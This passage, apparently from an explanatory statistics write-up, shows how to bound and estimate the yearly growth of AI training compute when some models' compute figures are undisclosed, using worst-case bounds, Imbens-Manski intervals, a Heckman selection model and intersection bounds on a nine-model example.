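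A higher compute value raises the slope if the model was released after the mean date and lowers it if the model was released before. The lowest slope therefore comes from setting every later model to its lower limit and every earlier model to its upper limit. The highest slope comes from doing the reverse.

In the nine-model example, all three unreported models were released after the mean date. Suppose the analyst accepts an upper limit of 27.0 for all of them, which 100,000 chips could reach in about seven and a half months under the earlier hardware assumptions. A then lies between 26.0 and 27.0, and B between 26.5 and 27.0. No evidence gives a lower bound for C, so the analyst has to assume one, here 24.5 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

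| Limits used | A | B | C | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower limits | 26.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 0.427 | 2.7× |
| All upper limits | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 0.649 | 4.5× |

Model C accounts for 0.161 of the 0.222 difference between the two slopes, because it has the widest range of possible compute and comes from the final year, where each log unit changes the slope most. Evidence that C's log compute was at least 25.5 would raise the lowest growth rate from 2.7× to 3.1×. Without a lower limit on C's compute, the slope would have no lower limit.

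Dropping C would narrow the range to 3.5–4.3× a year, but doing so is the same as assuming that C lies exactly on the line fitted to the other eight models.

The bounds don't assume normally distributed scatter, a particular reason for non-disclosure, or constant growth. They describe the least-squares line through the true values, whatever path those values followed. If expected log compute did follow a straight line, an analyst could estimate its slope, apart from sampling error, from the years before disclosure fell (years 0 to 3 in the example, which gave 4.0× a year). The wide range therefore matters most to an analyst who thinks growth may have changed in the last two years.

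### Adding sampling error

A worst-case range shows how much the estimate could change because three compute values are unknown, whereas a confidence interval shows how much it could change with a different sample of models. The range doesn't imply that values near its middle are more likely than values near its ends. Molinari points out that a larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce the identification problem unless the new data are better, for example because fewer values are missing.

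An analyst can combine the two kinds of uncertainty by extending the range at both ends. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) distinguishes an interval that covers the entire range with 90% probability from one that covers the true value with 90% probability. The second can be narrower because the true value can be close to only one end of a wide range. In large samples, it extends 1.28 standard errors beyond each end, compared with 1.645 for the first.

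This shortcut fails when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. Coverage can fall towards 80% rather than the intended 90%. Imbens and Manski correct this with a multiplier that rises smoothly from 1.28 to 1.645 as the range narrows. *Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (2016) directly addresses regressions with interval outcomes.

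In the example, the ordinary standard errors of the two extreme fits are 0.122 for the lower slope and 0.093 for the upper one. The corrected multiplier is about 1.29, so the combined 90% interval for the slope is 0.27 to 0.77, or growth of 1.9× to 5.9× a year. This is only a rough calculation, because the method is designed for large samples and the example has only nine models.

With 100 times as many models in the same pattern, the combined interval would narrow to between 2.6× and 4.6×, barely wider than the worst-case range. The complete-case interval would narrow to almost a single value, about 3.2×, even though a third of the models would still have no compute figure.

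### Modelling the decision to disclose

Some analysts will want a single estimate that allows for disclosure to depend on compute. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) explains that the observed data cannot provide one without some assumptions, and that a common approach is to restrict both the distribution of the data and the process that selects which values are missing. The economist James Heckman's selection model does this through two equations:

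log10 C = a + b·t + e

D = g₀ + g₁·t + g₂·z + u

The first equation is the usual trend. In the second, D is a model's unobserved tendency to have a compute figure, and a figure exists when D is above zero. The variable z affects disclosure but not compute. The errors e and u are jointly normal, with standard deviations σ and 1 and correlation ρ. Models above the trend are less likely to have a figure if ρ is negative and more likely if ρ is positive.

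Among models with figures, average log compute is

a + b·t + ρσ·λ, where λ = φ(g)/Φ(g) and g = g₀ + g₁·t + g₂·z

The last term is the average error among disclosed models, which complete-case analysis assumes is constant over time. If the share of models with figures falls from 90% to 30%, λ rises from 0.19 to 1.16, and with σ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5 the average error falls from −0.05 to −0.29. Over five years, that change would make the complete-case slope about 0.05 too low, the same bias as in the earlier illustration with open and closed models.

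The usual two-step method first uses every model with a release date to estimate each model's probability of having a compute figure. It then calculates λ for the models with figures and adds it to the trend regression, where its coefficient estimates ρσ.

Without z, λ depends only on release date, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of secrecy from a change in the growth rate. In the nine-model example, every model from years 0 to 3 has a compute figure, as do half of those from year 4 and a third of those from year 5. If the analyst uses these shares as the probabilities of disclosure, λ is zero in years 0 to 3, 0.80 in year 4 and 1.09 in year 5. Adding λ to the regression raises the slope from 0.506 to 0.600 (4.0× a year), with a coefficient of −0.42 on λ.

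This is weak evidence that developers hid their largest models. The estimate of 4.0× comes almost entirely from years 0 to 3, and the regression treats the slower growth in years 4 and 5 as an effect of secrecy. The coefficient is also too large to be credible. Since ρ can't be below −1, σ would have to be at least 0.42, but the scatter in the first four years is only about 0.16. Growth may have slowed, or the result may be chance, since the standard error of the coefficient is 0.22.

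A useful z would allow the analyst to compare models from the same date that had different chances of disclosure for reasons unrelated to their compute. Several variables might seem suitable:

| Candidate for z | Why it may affect disclosure | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Access type | Outsiders can estimate open models more easily | Closed models are probably larger |
| Date of a company's switch to secrecy | The policy covers all its later models | The company may switch just as it scales up |
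| Legal duty to disclose | The developer has less choice | The duty may depend on compute, and the figure may stay with the regulator |
| Developer's country | Some companies avoid foreign scrutiny | Export controls also limit access to chips |
| Outsiders' effort to estimate compute | More effort produces more figures | Outsiders tend to study the largest models first |

A company-wide policy is probably the least bad of these, if the company adopted it for reasons unrelated to the size of its next model. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* reports that many companies switched in 2024, which leaves little variation between companies at any one date. It also notes that the EU AI Act requires some disclosure for systems within its scope, but the Act's threshold for systemic risk is a compute figure, so a legal duty based on that threshold can't serve as z.

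A valid z is also useful without the assumption of normal errors. Molinari describes *intersection bounds*, which are found by calculating a worst-case range for each value of z and keeping only the part that all the ranges share. Suppose that, among models released in one year, 90% of those from companies with an open policy have compute figures, compared with 30% of those from companies with a secretive policy. The disclosed models average 26.0 in both groups, and every undisclosed model lies between 24.5 and 27.0. The mean for all models then lies between 25.85 and 26.10 in the open group and between 24.95 and 26.70 in the secretive group. If policy is unrelated to compute, both groups have the same mean, so it must lie between 25.85 and 26.10. If the ranges didn't overlap, and sampling error couldn't explain the gap, policy would have to be related to compute and could not serve as z.
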